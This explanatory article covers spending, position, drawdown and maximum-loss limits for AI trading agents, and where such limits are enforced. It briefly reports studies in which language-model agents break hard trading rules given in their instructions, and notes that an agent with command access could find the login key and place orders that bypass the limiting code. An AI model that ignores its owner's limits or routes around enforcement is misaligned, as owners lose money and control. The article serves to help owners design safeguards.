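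An agent's owner could repeat several of Credit Suisse's mistakes. The owner could rely on a limit that only produces warnings, or raise it whenever the agent reaches it. The owner might also use the agent's good record to justify an increase. When the bank's risk staff asked for the temporary increase in October, they pointed out that Archegos had always met its margin calls. An owner who runs agents at several brokers could also miss a concentration across them. Archegos held similar positions at six or more other banks, and Credit Suisse saw only its own part.

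The comparison is weaker in other respects. Archegos was openly over its limits for most of the period, so its history shows the danger of overriding limits better than it shows how compliant trades add up. The bank's staff were also afraid of losing a client, and Credit Suisse thinks Archegos probably deceived them about the extent of its positions, whereas an agent's owner has no client to keep happy and can see everything in the account. Archegos also traded with far more than its own money and left its banks to cover what it couldn't pay, while the owner of the example account can lose only the deposit.

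## Dividing and pacing the permitted spending

Under the budget and position limit, the agent can still spend $3,000 in one morning, spend another $3,000 a month later, and buy back into a company right after selling its shares at a loss. An owner can prevent this with extra rules on how fast the agent spends, what it buys, and how much it can buy after losing money. The rules below restrict only purchases, so the agent can always sell.

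### Releasing the budget gradually

Instead of making the whole $3,000 available at once, the software can keep an allowance that starts at $600, grows by $80 a day and never exceeds $600. Each purchase reduces it. In any stretch of T days, the agent can then spend at most

$600 + $80 × T

This comes to $680 in one day and $3,000 in 30 days, so the allowance enforces the original budget without a separate 30-day count.

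The paced allowance also slows down mistakes. Under the original budget, an agent stuck in a loop could send twelve $250 orders in a morning. With the allowance, it can send two, then has to wait about two days for the third and about three days for each one after that.

Carrying over unspent money matters because an agent that got $80 each morning and lost whatever it hadn't spent by midnight could never place a $250 order. A $600 allowance that reset every seven and a half days would release money at the same average rate as the paced one, but the agent could spend $600 just before a reset and another $600 just after.

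Unfilled orders can push a day's purchases above the daily maximum. Suppose the agent reserves $250 for a limit order, and the allowance grows back to $600 before the order fills. If the order fills on the day the agent spends that $600, it spends $850 in total that day. The software can prevent this by pausing the allowance's growth whenever the unspent allowance and the reservations add up to $600.

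Pacing only delays the buildup of holdings. An agent that never sells could still invest the full $10,000 in about 118 days, compared with 90 under the original budget.

Barton and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that pace matters. In their fleet, 205 of the 6,400 closed positions ended in liquidation, where the exchange closes a leveraged position because losses have used up most of the money backing it. Trend-following agents on the highest trading-frequency setting held about 11% of all positions but had 128 of the liquidations. Trend-following agents on lower settings had no liquidations in 411 positions. But customers chose the settings, so the fast agents may have differed in other ways. Customers' written strategies also routinely overrode the frequency setting, so such a setting cannot replace a hard limit.

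### Streaming permissions in crypto wallets

Some crypto wallets can release money gradually. MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions reference* describes a "stream" permission with a starting amount, a rate per second and an optional maximum. To copy the paced allowance, an owner would set a starting amount of 600 USDC and a rate of about 0.000926 USDC per second, or 80 USDC a day.

A stream's maximum caps the total the permission ever releases, not the unspent balance. With a maximum of 3,000 USDC, an agent that spent nothing for 30 days could then spend all 3,000 at once, after which the permission would release nothing more. Streams have no maximum by default, so an agent idle for 100 days would have 8,600 USDC available.

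A per-second rate can also allow more spending than it appears to. In an example from MetaMask's *Use ERC-20 token permissions*, a stream starts at 1 USDC and adds 0.1 USDC per second up to a maximum of 2 USDC, which it reaches in ten seconds. Without the maximum, the same rate would release 8,640 USDC a day.

According to MetaMask's *Supported Advanced Permissions*, token streams work in the standard wallet from version 13.23.0. TokenPocket, another crypto wallet, documents the same type of permission. Coinbase's spend permissions renew each period instead of streaming, but they can have an end date, after which the owner must approve any more money for the agent.

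A stream has no setting for which asset the agent buys, so the owner still needs a position limit.

### Buying in stages

The owner can also pace purchases of each asset. In the example account, the agent could spend at most $250 on any one company in a rolling week. It would also need the owner's approval for any purchase that takes a holding above $500, half the $1,000 position limit. Reaching the limit would then take at least three weeks.

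This helps most when the agent acts on false news. In the earlier example of the fake takeover story, the 25% fall would cost $62.50 instead of $250 if the company denied the story a day later.

*AllPath* (2026) describes a personal trading agent whose design would suit this kind of review. Each strategy is a file that records the reason for the position and the rules for entering and leaving it. The owner gives each rule an authorization level. At "auto", the software trades within risk caps, while at "confirm" it holds the order for approval. An owner could use "auto" for the first half of a position and "confirm" for the second. Before approving the second half, the owner can check whether the recorded reason still holds, as well as whether the price has moved.

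A drawback of staged buying is that the agent may buy more each week as a price keeps falling. Only the review would stop it from reaching the full $1,000, and an owner who has approved twenty orders in a row may not look closely at the next one.

### Separate budgets for separate groups

A sub-budget caps how much the agent spends on a group of related assets over a period, while a group limit caps how much of them it holds. The owner could divide the $3,000 into rolling 30-day sub-budgets of $1,000 each for financial companies, technology companies and everything else.

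Any unspent part of a group's sub-budget has to stay in that group. If the agent could move it, it could put $3,000 into banks in a month when only bank shares looked attractive, and a 40% fall would then cost $1,200. With a separate $1,000 sub-budget for banks, the same fall would cost at most $400.

The software sometimes refuses an order even though most of the overall budget is unspent. A looser version allows up to $1,500 per group within the same $3,000 total. This blocks fewer orders but allows a larger loss in one group and lets two groups use up the money meant for the third.

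Sub-budgets also renew, so an agent that never sells could hold $3,000 of bank shares at cost by day 61 unless the owner limits holdings as well.

### A cap on everything the agent holds

A total exposure cap limits the combined value of all open positions. With a cap of $5,000 in the example account, an agent that never sells must stop buying after 55 days of paced spending. If its holdings then fall by 40%, it loses $2,000, compared with $4,000 if it had invested the whole account.

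Waiting does not create more room under a fixed cap on holdings, but a fall in prices does if the software measures holdings at market value. If an agent has reached a $5,000 cap and its holdings fall 40% to $3,000, it can buy another $2,000 during the crash.

### Less room after losses

Two changes make it harder for an agent to keep buying as it loses money. The first applies to each asset separately, and reduces the room for new purchases by any recent losses from selling that asset:

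room = L − H − O − K

As before, L is the position limit, H is the current holding (at cost or market value, whichever is larger), and O is the total of open buy orders. K is the agent's total losses from selling the asset in the last 90 days.

If the agent sells a $1,000 holding for $500 after the price halves, this rule lets it buy back only $500 of the shares, while the ordinary limit would allow $1,000. If the agent keeps selling and buying back as much as it can after each halving, it loses $937.50 over four halvings, the same as if it had kept its first purchase. Under the ordinary limit, it would lose $2,000. Within any 90 days, its losses on money spent on one company cannot exceed $1,000 plus trading costs.

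Gains should not increase the amount an agent is allowed to spend. In Lee and colleagues' slot-machine experiment, models that chose their own bets raised the fraction of their money at stake by 28% after a single win.

This rule can't recognize the same mistake in a different company. An agent that loses $500 on one airline can spend the full $1,000 on another. The second change deals with this by tightening the limits for the whole account as its drawdown grows. The software multiplies both the $80 daily refill and the $5,000 exposure cap by

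1 − drawdown / 20%

| Drawdown | Daily refill | Total exposure cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $80 | $5,000 |
| 5% | $60 | $3,750 |
| 10% | $40 | $2,500 |
| 20% or more | $0 | $0 |

This works like a loss halt at a 20% drawdown and slows the agent at smaller ones. It also fixes the problem of buying into a crash. If the account peaked at $10,000, each $100 fall in the value of its holdings frees $100 of room under the cap but lowers the cap by $250.

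The calculation depends on an accurate account value. A new deposit would hide a drawdown, so the software has to adjust the peak for deposits and withdrawals. An account that has sold everything after a 20% loss will stay frozen, because it holds nothing that could recover. The owner then has to decide whether to let the agent trade again.

### Letting winners run without adding to them

If a price increase pushes a holding above the position limit, a drift rule blocks further purchases but does not force the agent to sell. A limit based on the larger of cost and market value already does this.

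The agent could keep the $1,000 holding that quadrupled, but the holding would use $4,000 of the $5,000 total exposure cap, leaving only $1,000 for everything else. Since the rule doesn't shrink such a holding, the owner may want a notification when one reaches, say, twice the limit.

### Working back from a bearable loss

The numbers in these rules should be based on how much the owner can afford to lose. Suppose that is $2,000, and the owner thinks a bad crash could cut the total value of the agent's holdings by 40%. Dividing $2,000 by 0.4 gives the $5,000 exposure cap. For crypto, where an 80% fall is plausible, the cap would be $2,500.

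The drawdown adjustment keeps this calculation valid as the account loses money. When the account is down 10%, or $1,000, the cap is $2,500. A further 40% fall in the holdings costs at most $1,000, so the total loss is still at most $2,000. More generally, ignoring trading costs, the account stays at or above $8,000 unless its holdings fall by more than 40% after the agent's latest purchase.

The right refill rate depends on how often the owner checks the account. An owner who checks once a week could find up to $1,160 of unwanted purchases (the $600 maximum plus seven days of refills at $80 a day). If they all fell 40%, the loss would be $464. With monthly checks, the purchases could reach $3,000 and the loss $1,200. An owner who finds that too much can lower the refill rate or check more often. The maximum should be at least as large as one ordinary order, or the agent will never be able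 to place one.

The owner can base the position limit on how much they are willing to lose if one company collapses. With the $1,000 limit, one company's bankruptcy would use up half of the bearable loss.

### The Kelly criterion and wrong forecasts

The Kelly criterion, the growth-maximizing formula behind Raven-Agent's stakes, instead bases the size of a trade on how good the agent thinks it is. For a repeated bet at even odds, where the agent either gains or loses its stake, the average growth rate per bet is

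p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

Here p is the chance of winning and f is the fraction of the account at stake. The rate is highest when f = 2p − 1.

An agent that estimates its chance of winning at 55% will therefore stake 10% of its account. But if the true chance is 52%, the right stake is 4%. Suppose the agent wins 520 of its next 1,000 bets. If it stakes 10% of its current balance each time, $10,000 becomes about $3,600, even though it wins more often than it loses. A 4% stake turns $10,000 into about $22,300. Halving the mistaken 10% stake to 5% produces about $21,200, nearly as much as the correct stake.

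Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, shows that an account shrinks toward zero in the long run if its stakes exceed about twice the correct fraction. For an even-odds bet with a 53% chance of winning, the correct stake is 6% of the account and the break-even point is just under 12%. Thorp also gives reasons to expect investors to overestimate a strategy's profit in the stock market. A strategy may look good only because someone searched past data until it did, and a strategy that works attracts other investors, whose money reduces the profit.

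For this reason, many traders use "fractional Kelly", staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. Xia and colleagues note that most implementations do this because the full formula is so sensitive to errors in the forecast. In Thorp's model, half Kelly gives up only a quarter of the growth rate. It also makes a severe loss much less likely. If c is the fraction of the Kelly amount, the chance of the account ever falling to half its starting value is

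(1/2)^(2/c − 1)

That is 1/2 for full Kelly, 1/8 for half Kelly and 1/128 for quarter Kelly.

These figures use a continuous approximation, which assumes that prices never jump and that the trader can adjust positions constantly at no cost. They also assume zero interest and a correct estimate of the edge. None of these assumptions holds exactly for a trading agent. Thorp points out that the S&P 500 fell 23% in one day in October 1987. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) gives an extreme example of the damage a single loss can do. With a 99% chance of winning at even odds, full Kelly stakes 98% of the account on each bet. Over 252 bets, there is a 92% chance of at least one loss, which would take 98% of the account's balance at that point.

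A long run of favorable bets can still lose most of an account. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, reports a simulation of 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14% of the stake. The account finished above half its starting value in 91.6% of 1,000 full-Kelly runs and 99% of half-Kelly runs. The worst full-Kelly run lost 98%, and the worst half-Kelly run lost 85.5%. All of these losses were due to bad luck, because the simulated forecasts were correct.

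*Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (Busseti, Ryu and Boyd, 2016) modifies Kelly betting to limit the chance of a large loss. The trader sets a limit, such as "less than a 10% chance of ever falling 30% below the starting value", and the method finds the bets that grow capital fastest among those it can guarantee will meet the limit. This example limit also keeps the chance of ever losing half the starting value to about 1.1% or less. Applied to the 55% bet, it gives a stake of about 2.7%, close to quarter Kelly. The result still depends on the 55% win probability being correct.

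For shares, the Kelly formula can give position sizes that no cautious owner would accept. Thorp's version divides the expected return above the interest rate by the variance of the return. With his rough estimates for the S&P 500 (an 11% return, 6% interest and a 15% standard deviation), the formula gives an investment of 222% of the account, which would require borrowing.

Language models have a poor record at this kind of sizing. In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models a simulated betting account for the 2023–24 English Premier League season, with real odds and the aim of maximizing long-run growth. Every model lost money on average over five runs, and only 3 of 25 runs made a profit. The best model, GPT-5.4, lost an average of 8%. The bookmakers' margin of about 5.3% made it difficult to profit, but the models could bet pennies, so one that recognized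 it had no edge could have kept almost all its money. Grady and colleagues concluded that the models were bad at allowing for errors in their own estimates.

Making an agent calculate its risk may not reduce the risk it takes. Barton and colleagues tried prompts that required agents to state how far they were from liquidation before opening a position. Agents did so in 45% of cases but chose the same position sizes. Positions opened with such a statement ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the others, perhaps because agents made the statement when they were already planning an aggressive trade.

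An agent can reasonably use fractional Kelly to choose a trade size, as long as the software still applies the owner's limits. On the 55% bet, the example account's order cap allows the quarter Kelly stake of $250 but blocks the full Kelly stake of $1,000.

### Sixty days under a complete policy

The owner of the example account replaces the simple budget and position limit with this policy. The drawdown factor is 1 − drawdown / 20%.

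| Rule | Setting |
|---|---|
| Order cap | $250 |
| Paced allowance | Holds up to $600 and refills at $80 a day times the drawdown factor |
| Staged entry | $250 per company in any 7 days, with owner approval for a holding above $500 |
| Sub-budgets | $1,000 in any 30 days for each of financial, technology and all other companies |
| Position room | $1,000 minus losses from selling that company's shares in the last 90 days, with holdings measured at the larger of cost and market value |
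| Total exposure cap | $5,000 times the drawdown factor, with holdings measured at market value |

Every order is for $250 and fills at once without fees. Prices stay the same except for four changes:

- On day 18, Bank A's share price falls 40%, and the agent sells its $750 holding for $450.
- On day 24, its $500 holding in Software C rises to $1,100.
- On day 50, everything it holds falls 25%.
- On day 57, everything it holds rises 10%.

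| Day | Accepted purchases | Refused orders and reasons | Allowance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bank A, Software C | Bank A again (weekly limit); Bank B (only $100 of allowance left) | $100 |
| 3 | Bank B | None | $10 |
| 8 | Bank A | None | $160 |
| 10 | Software C | None | $70 |
| 15 | Bank A, with owner approval | None | $220 |
| 16 | None | Bank B (financial sub-budget used up) | $300 |
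| 18 | Retailer D | None | $210 |
| 24 | Drugmaker E, Grocer F | Software C (holding already worth $1,100) | $100 |
| 31 | Bank A, Chipmaker G | None | $100 |
| 38 | Bank A, Chipmaker G | None | $100 |
| 45 | Bank B, Software H | Bank A (room for only $200 more) | $100 |
| 50 | None | Retailer D (total exposure cap) | $500 |
| 57 | Retailer D | None | $350 |

The extra $250 that the owner approves on day 15 adds $100 to the loss when Bank A's shares fall three days later. The review gives the owner a chance to stop the purchase, but the owner has no better information than the agent.

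The agent sells at a $300 loss on day 18, which lowers the limit on its Bank A position to $700 until day 108. Even within that limit, it can't buy again immediately, because its earlier purchases have used up the financial sub-budget. It resumes buying on day 31, when the purchase from day 1 drops out of the 30-day count. By day 45 it holds $500 of Bank A, and buying another $250 would exceed the $700 limit.

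On day 50, the account drops from its peak of $10,300 to $9,400, a drawdown of 8.7%. The drawdown factor falls to about 0.56, which lowers the exposure cap to about $2,816. The agent's holdings are worth $2,700, so a $250 buy order would exceed the cap, even though the allowance covers it. A week later, a partial recovery raises the cap to about $3,471, and the software accepts the same order.

The agent places no more orders before day 60. It has spent $4,000, while the original budget would have allowed $6,000, and the account is worth $9,670, including $3,220 of shares. Each of the six refused orders, when the agent sent it, would have met the original order cap, budget and position limit (measured at cost).

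## Leverage, short sales and options: when spending does not measure risk

In the 60-day example, the agent pays for every purchase in full, so it can never lose more on a trade than it spends. Both limits depend on this. An agent that can borrow, sell shares it doesn't own or sell options can lose many times what it spends, and some of these trades bring cash into the account at the start.

### Leverage

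Suppose the agent buys a futures contract, whose value rises and falls with the price of an asset, and puts up $250 of margin at ten times leverage. The position has a notional value of $2,500, so a 10% fall in the price costs $250 and uses up the margin. A 20% fall costs $500, twice what the agent appeared to spend.

If the software counts only margin, the $3,000 budget allows twelve of these positions, with a total notional value of $30,000. If they all fall by 10%, the account loses $3,000, and if they all fall by one-third, it loses its entire $10,000. The $1,000 position limit would let the agent control $10,000 of a single asset.

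Exchanges try to close a leveraged position before its margin runs out, but prices can move too fast for this, and the exchange may be able to draw on more of the customer's money. Coinbase automatically moves cash from a customer's main account to the futures account to meet margin requirements. It recommends isolated portfolios for agents, but these can hold only crypto bought outright, and customers can trade US futures only from their default portfolio. So an owner whose agent trades US futures on Coinbase can't rely on a small, separate deposit to cap the loss.

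A spending limit that counts notional value caps the loss on a futures position that gains when the price rises, as long as the price can't go below zero. A position with $3,000 of notional value can then lose at most $3,000. Coinbase's spending limits cover futures, but the company does not specify whether they count margin or notional value.

A loss halt protects less when the agent uses leverage. Coinbase now offers one with a percentage threshold that the customer sets, according to The Paypers. With $30,000 of positions in a $10,000 account, a 1.7% fall in price triggers a halt set at 5%, and the positions stay open afterwards.

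### Short sales

In a short sale, the agent borrows shares, sells them and has to buy them back later. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* gives the example of a stock sold short at $60. The seller gains $20 a share if the price falls to $40 and loses $20 a share if it rises to $80. The possible loss is unlimited because a share price can keep rising. The seller also pays interest on the borrowed shares and has to cover any dividends.

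Suppose the agent sells ten shares short at $60. The account receives $600, and a budget based on net outlay then allows $600 more spending. If the price triples to $180, the agent has to pay $1,800 to buy the shares back, so it loses $1,200. That loss is more than the position limit, although the position was worth only $600 when the agent opened it.

A short position grows as it loses money, whereas a holding of ordinary shares shrinks. A limit on notional value can stop the agent from selling more shares short, but it can't stop the existing position from growing.

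The example account's budget never blocks a sale, but the agent can close a short position only by buying the asset back. If the agent has already used its budget, the software would refuse that purchase while the loss kept growing, unless it exempts purchases that close a short position.

### Calls, puts and spreads

A call option gives its buyer the right to buy shares, usually 100 of them, at a fixed price called the strike, on or before an expiry date. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell them at the strike. The buyer pays a premium and can't lose more than that, so the original limits work for bought options if the software counts premiums. Counting notional value would be too strict, because an option that costs $200 and controls $5,000 of shares would exceed the $1,000 position limit even though the buyer can lose only $200.

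The seller of an option, also called its writer, receives the premium and must trade at the strike price if the buyer exercises the option. An agent that sells a call without owning the shares has no maximum loss, because it may have to buy them at any price. An agent that sells a put can lose no more than the strike price minus the premium, but this can still be large.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, use the example of a bull put spread. The agent sells a put with a $100 strike and buys a put on the same stock with a $95 strike and the same expiry. It receives $1 a share more in premium than it pays, or $100 per contract. If the share price then falls to $80, the agent owes $2,000 on the put it sold and receives $1,500 from the put it bought. After the $100 credit, it loses $400. Below $95, gains on the put it bought fully offset any further losses on the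 put it sold.

| Share price at expiry | Result of the spread | Result of selling only the $100 put |
|---|---|---|
| $100 or more | $100 gain | $100 gain |
| $97 | $200 loss | $200 loss |
| $95 | $400 loss | $400 loss |
| $80 | $400 loss | $1,900 loss |
| $0 | $400 loss | $9,900 loss |

Without the $95 put, the maximum loss rises from $400 to $9,900, nearly the whole example account. The last column uses the same $100 premium for simplicity. In practice, the agent would receive a larger premium because it wouldn't be paying for that put. The maximum loss would then be slightly less than $9,900, and the riskier trade would earn more than the spread whenever the share price stayed above about $95.

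A spending budget would favor the riskier trade. If the $95 put costs $150 and the budget counts purchases, the spread uses $150 of the budget, while selling the $100 put alone uses none.

An agent could make this mistake without reading anything false. Most protective puts expire worthless, so an article could accurately describe them as a drag on returns, and a filter for false or malicious text would not block it. Wang and Saxena did not test how often agents would drop the protective put after reading such an article, but human managers have taken the same kind of risk. Wang and Saxena cite a fund that sold uncovered natural gas options. In 2018, after prices jumped 18%, the fund told about 290 clients that their balances were gone and that they might owe their broker more.

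### Safeguards in 26 options-trading systems

Wang and Saxena also checked whether the systems that connect agents to the options market would block such a trade. Their six GitHub searches found 765 projects, which a keyword filter reduced to 468. After reading those, they kept 215 that used a language model in options decisions or gave one the tools to trade. Of these, 198 dated from 2026, and 129 appeared in the two weeks around a single options-trading hackathon.

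They scored 26 systems: 8 agent interfaces run by brokers or exchanges, 2 academic systems and 16 open-source projects. The open-source projects included every eligible one they found with at least 20 GitHub stars, a measure of popularity, and nine less popular ones they chose to cover a range of designs.

The scores covered 18 safeguards. Seven deal with honest mistakes, such as calculating the maximum loss before a trade, and eleven with manipulation, such as checking where a news story came from. A system earned full marks for a safeguard only if something outside the language model enforced it, such as code or a broker's policy. It earned partial marks if the safeguard was an instruction to the model, an optional setting or a check the agent could clear on its own. It earned no marks if the public documents didn't mention the safeguard.

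| Finding | All 26 systems | The 8 broker interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Can place orders | 22 | 8 |
| Can trade without mandatory human approval | 17 | 6 |
| Enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model | 10 | 3 |
| Calculate and enforce a maximum loss before a trade | 4 | 2 |
| Can reach unlimited loss | 13 | 6 |
| Authenticate text sources or cross-check market data outside the model | 0 | 0 |

The six broker interfaces through which an agent can incur unlimited losses are those of OKX, Public, Webull, tastytrade, Interactive Brokers and TradeStation. At OKX, Public and Webull, an agent can open an uncovered position with a single request if the account permits it. Webull's code includes controls on notional value and quantity, but its checks for options orders do not use them. Alpaca and Robinhood do not offer uncovered options to agents.

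Ten systems earned full marks for a pre-trade limit, but they don't necessarily all cap order size, because mandatory human approval also qualified. Four of the ten can still take positions with unlimited potential loss. Wang and Saxena describe these four as capping order size, but three of them instead require a person to approve every order. The fourth is tastytrade's interface, and the only order check they describe for it is a trial run that the agent can confirm by itself. Even a size cap would not prevent unlimited loss, because a single uncovered call has no maximum loss.

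A customer asked to approve the order may not notice the missing put either, because the order looks like an ordinary one that collects a premium and doesn't show that the agent also meant to buy protection.

The two best-protected projects, alpaca-options-agent and Agentic-Trader, each enforce eight safeguards outside the model, but they had zero and three stars, respectively. No broker interface enforces more than three safeguards.

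These scores describe documented designs, and Wang and Saxena did not attack any running system. A safeguard that a company uses but doesn't document counts as missing, and one that a user has switched off counts as present. "Can reach unlimited loss" assumes the most permissive settings and the highest level of options approval, so many customers' accounts are safer than the scores indicate. One person scored the first 13 systems. The other 13 were scored with help from a language model, and no second person independently checked the scores. Wang and Saxena found no public report of an autonomous options agent losing money.

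The study's score for Interactive Brokers is partly out of date. The study lists the broker as requiring approval for every order, but on October 21, 2026, Interactive Brokers announced a service that lets agents trade without that approval. According to the company's *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*, the agent can use only cash that the customer moves into a separate partition, and it cannot trade on margin or sell shares short. These restrictions remove much of the danger that the study identified in the older service.

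### Restating the limits as maximum loss

The original guarantees can cover options and leverage if the software counts what a trade could lose instead of what it costs.

| Trade | Cash at the start | Notional value | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy shares | $250 paid | $250 | $250 |
| Buy futures at ten times leverage | $250 set aside | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Buy an option | $200 paid | $5,000 | $200 |
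| Open the put spread, with the share price at $100 | $100 received | $10,000 | $400 |
| Sell only the $100 put | $100 received | $10,000 | $9,900 |
| Sell ten shares short at $60 | $600 received | $600 | No maximum |

Let M be the most the agent could lose on everything it holds in one company, including orders waiting to fill, and let m be the amount a new order would add to M. The software accepts the order only if

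M + m ≤ L and U + m ≤ B

As before, L is the position limit and B is the budget. U is the total maximum loss added by orders in the last 30 days, including pending ones. Closing a position reduces M but not U, just as selling shares doesn't refill the original budget. For shares bought outright, m is the purchase price, so the limits work as before.

In the example account, the $1,000 position limit now allows two of the put spreads in one company, with a combined maximum loss of $800. The $3,000 budget allows seven, spread across at least four companies. Selling the $100 put by itself would exceed both limits. The $250 order cap, restated in the same way, would block even one spread. The owner would have to raise it to $400 or have the agent use spreads with a smaller maximum loss.

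The maximum loss of a spread is easy to calculate. In a proposed change to its margin rules, FINRA (2012) described a method that involves valuing every option at each strike price, adding up the gains and losses at each price, and taking the largest loss. For the put spread, neither put is worth anything if the shares are at $100. At $95, the agent owes $500, so its maximum loss is $400 after the credit.

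The method works only if the bought options fully offset the sold ones. The Federal Register (2012) notice of the proposal requires the bought and sold contracts of each type to cover equal value, and the sold options to expire no later than the bought ones. If the software applied the method to the $100 put alone, it would check only a share price of $100, where the agent owes nothing on the put, and miss the $9,900 loss. The software should therefore also check a price of zero and refuse any order that would leave the agent with uncovered calls.

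Some brokers already calculate a position's maximum loss. Interactive Brokers' *US Options Margin* allows the broker to require 102% of that loss as margin on certain spreads.

Counting maximum loss also changes which orders should be exempt as exits. Selling the $95 put looks like closing a position, but it could raise the maximum loss from $400 to nearly $9,900. Buying back shares sold short is a purchase, but it removes the risk of an unlimited loss. The software should exempt an order only if it doesn't increase the maximum loss, whether the agent is buying or selling.

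The $400 maximum also depends on how the agent opens and closes the spread. If it sends the two halves as separate orders and only the sale goes through, it has sold an unprotected put. Alpaca-options-agent avoids this by sending each spread as a single order.

A spread can also stop limiting losses at expiry. If the share price is $97 at expiry, the buyer of the $100 put can make the agent buy 100 shares for $10,000, while the $95 put expires worthless. The agent then owns $9,700 of shares with no protection. As a simple precaution, the software can close every spread at least a day before expiry. None of the 26 systems in Wang and Saxena's study earned full marks for handling this kind of event.

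### When there is no maximum loss

Short sales and uncovered calls have no maximum loss, so software that enforces a dollar limit on maximum loss should refuse both. Wang and Saxena recommend that brokers restrict agents to trades with a finite maximum loss and require a separate approval, which no agent can grant itself, for uncovered options.

The agent can still bet on a falling price by buying a put, which can lose only its premium. It could also sell shares short and buy a call to limit its loss. If it sells 100 shares short at $60 and pays $1 a share for a call with a $65 strike, it can lose at most $600, plus borrowing costs, until the call expires.

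A stop-loss order does not reliably limit the loss on a short sale. Suppose the agent sells ten shares short at $60 and places an order to buy them back if the price reaches $66. The order is meant to limit the loss to $60. If an overnight takeover offer makes the stock open at $90, the agent loses $300.

A trade can have a defined maximum loss and still be far too risky for the account. Interactive Brokers' permission level for strategies with "limited maximum potential loss" includes selling puts, according to FX News Group's *Interactive Brokers adds two levels of options trading permissions*. Under TradeStation's *Options margin requirements*, an account that sells a cash-covered put must set aside the full strike value minus the premium, which is $9,900 for the $100 put. The cash ensures that the agent can pay, but the agent can still lose all of it. The owner therefore needs the $1,000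 limit on maximum loss as well as a list of permitted trades.

The broker may not offer such a list. Coinbase plans to let customers switch off derivatives for their agents, but The Paypers reported in November 2026 that this control had not launched.

### Stress-loss limits

Some owners will find a limit on maximum loss too strict. Under such a limit, a $2,500 futures position in a broad stock index counts as a possible $2,500 loss, even though the index is very unlikely to fall to zero. A stress-loss limit instead caps the agent's loss in chosen scenarios. If the worst scenario is a 40% crash, the same position counts as a $1,000 loss.

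Brokers and exchanges set margin in a similar way. According to Interactive Brokers' *Margin Requirements*, futures margin is based on a standard set of one-day scenarios, and the clearing house that guarantees a product's trades sets the range of price changes for that product.

Unlike a limit on maximum loss, a stress-loss limit can cover short sales and uncovered options, but the result depends heavily on the scenario. Suppose the share price is $100 and the agent sells only the $100 put. If the worst scenario is a 10% fall by expiry, the loss is $900 and the software allows the trade under a $1,000 limit. If the worst scenario is a 20% fall, the loss is $1,900 and the software refuses the trade. An owner who wants the trade to go through can choose the milder scenario, as Credit Suisse did for Archegos.

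Before expiry, the calculation also needs a model of option prices. These depend partly on implied volatility, the size of future price swings implied by an option's market price. Wang and Saxena give the example of a 30-day call with its strike at the current share price. If an agent buys it at 80% implied volatility and implied volatility then falls to 25%, the agent loses money unless the share price rises by more than 8.7%.

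The seller of a call can lose money when volatility rises, even if the share price doesn't move. On a $100 stock, the Black–Scholes formula, a standard model of option prices, values a 30-day call at about $286 per contract when volatility is 25% and $913 when it is 80%. If volatility jumps from 25% to 80% just after the agent sells the call, the agent has an unrealized loss of about $627. A stress test that changes only share prices would not show this loss.

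For the example account, a stress-loss limit is most useful as an additional check on trades that already have a maximum loss. An owner who still wants to allow short sales should choose an extreme scenario, such as the share price tripling. Under the $1,000 limit, the agent could short at most $500 of one company's shares, and it would still lose $1,500 if the price quadrupled.

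## Where the limits are enforced, and what makes them hold

The owner of the example account could put the $3,000 budget and the $1,000 position limit in the agent's instructions, in the code that passes on its orders, in the broker's or wallet provider's systems, or in a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain). These places differ in who can change the limits and in what information can be used to check them.

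### Four places for a limit

| Place | Who can change or bypass the limit | What the check can take into account |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's instructions | The owner can edit it, and the agent can misread or disregard it | Whatever figures the agent has, including wrong or outdated ones |
| Surrounding code | Anyone who controls the computer it runs on, which may include the agent | Every account and price source the owner connects |
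| Broker or wallet provider | The provider, and anyone with the owner's login | Orders and holdings at that provider |
| Smart contract | Anyone the contract authorizes, often the owner | Activity on its own blockchain, plus any prices that an outside source supplies |

The surrounding code can apply the most detailed rules, such as staged buying and sub-budgets, because the owner decides what goes into it. But it protects the account only if the agent has no other route to the broker. An agent that can run commands on the same computer might find the account's login key and send an order directly. In the Prediction Arena experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the models no command-line or file access and required every order to go through the experiment's own software.

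Fireblocks, which provides crypto wallets to businesses, keeps the signing key away from its payment agent. The agent asks Fireblocks to sign each payment, and Fireblocks first checks it against rules that can cap a single payment and the total for an hour or a day. The agent's own code has no spending limit. It can check that the wallet holds enough money, but Fireblocks warns that this does not limit spending, because a well-funded wallet will pay whatever the merchant asks. Fireblocks says its rules hold even if someone takes over the agent's computer, and it advises customers to require two people to approve any rule change. These are a vendor's claims about its own product. The rules also apply to payments, so the owner of a trading agent would still need to enforce a position limit elsewhere.

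Fireblocks also recommends keeping a small balance in the wallet and topping it up on a schedule. The agent can't spend more than the wallet holds, even if every other check fails. This limits a trading agent's total spending less, because the agent can spend the proceeds of each sale again.

A smart contract can block a transfer without relying on a company's servers, as Base's spend permissions do. But a contract has no direct access to data on shares held at a broker, and it needs an outside price source to convert tokens into dollars. Anyone who can manipulate that price can weaken the limit.

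For the example account, the owner could use whatever limits the broker offers and put the position limit and pacing rules in separate code that alone holds the login key. The limits are still worth including in the agent's instructions, so that the agent wastes less time on orders the software will refuse.

### Limits that exist only in the prompt

Language models break the limits in their instructions too often for an owner to rely on them. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LiveMACE* by having five models trade 17 US stocks and six cryptocurrencies with simulated money at live prices for about 30 days, making decisions every four hours. The instructions gave the models a set of trading rules, ranked hard constraints above softer preferences, and told the models to state which rules they had checked. A separate program then checked each decision.

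| Model | Pass rate on hard rules | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88% | 5.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 61% | 4.4% |

An agent that makes six decisions a day and breaks a hard rule in 11% of them breaks one about every day and a half. The owner might not notice this from the agent's returns, since DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 earned almost the same return despite very different pass rates.

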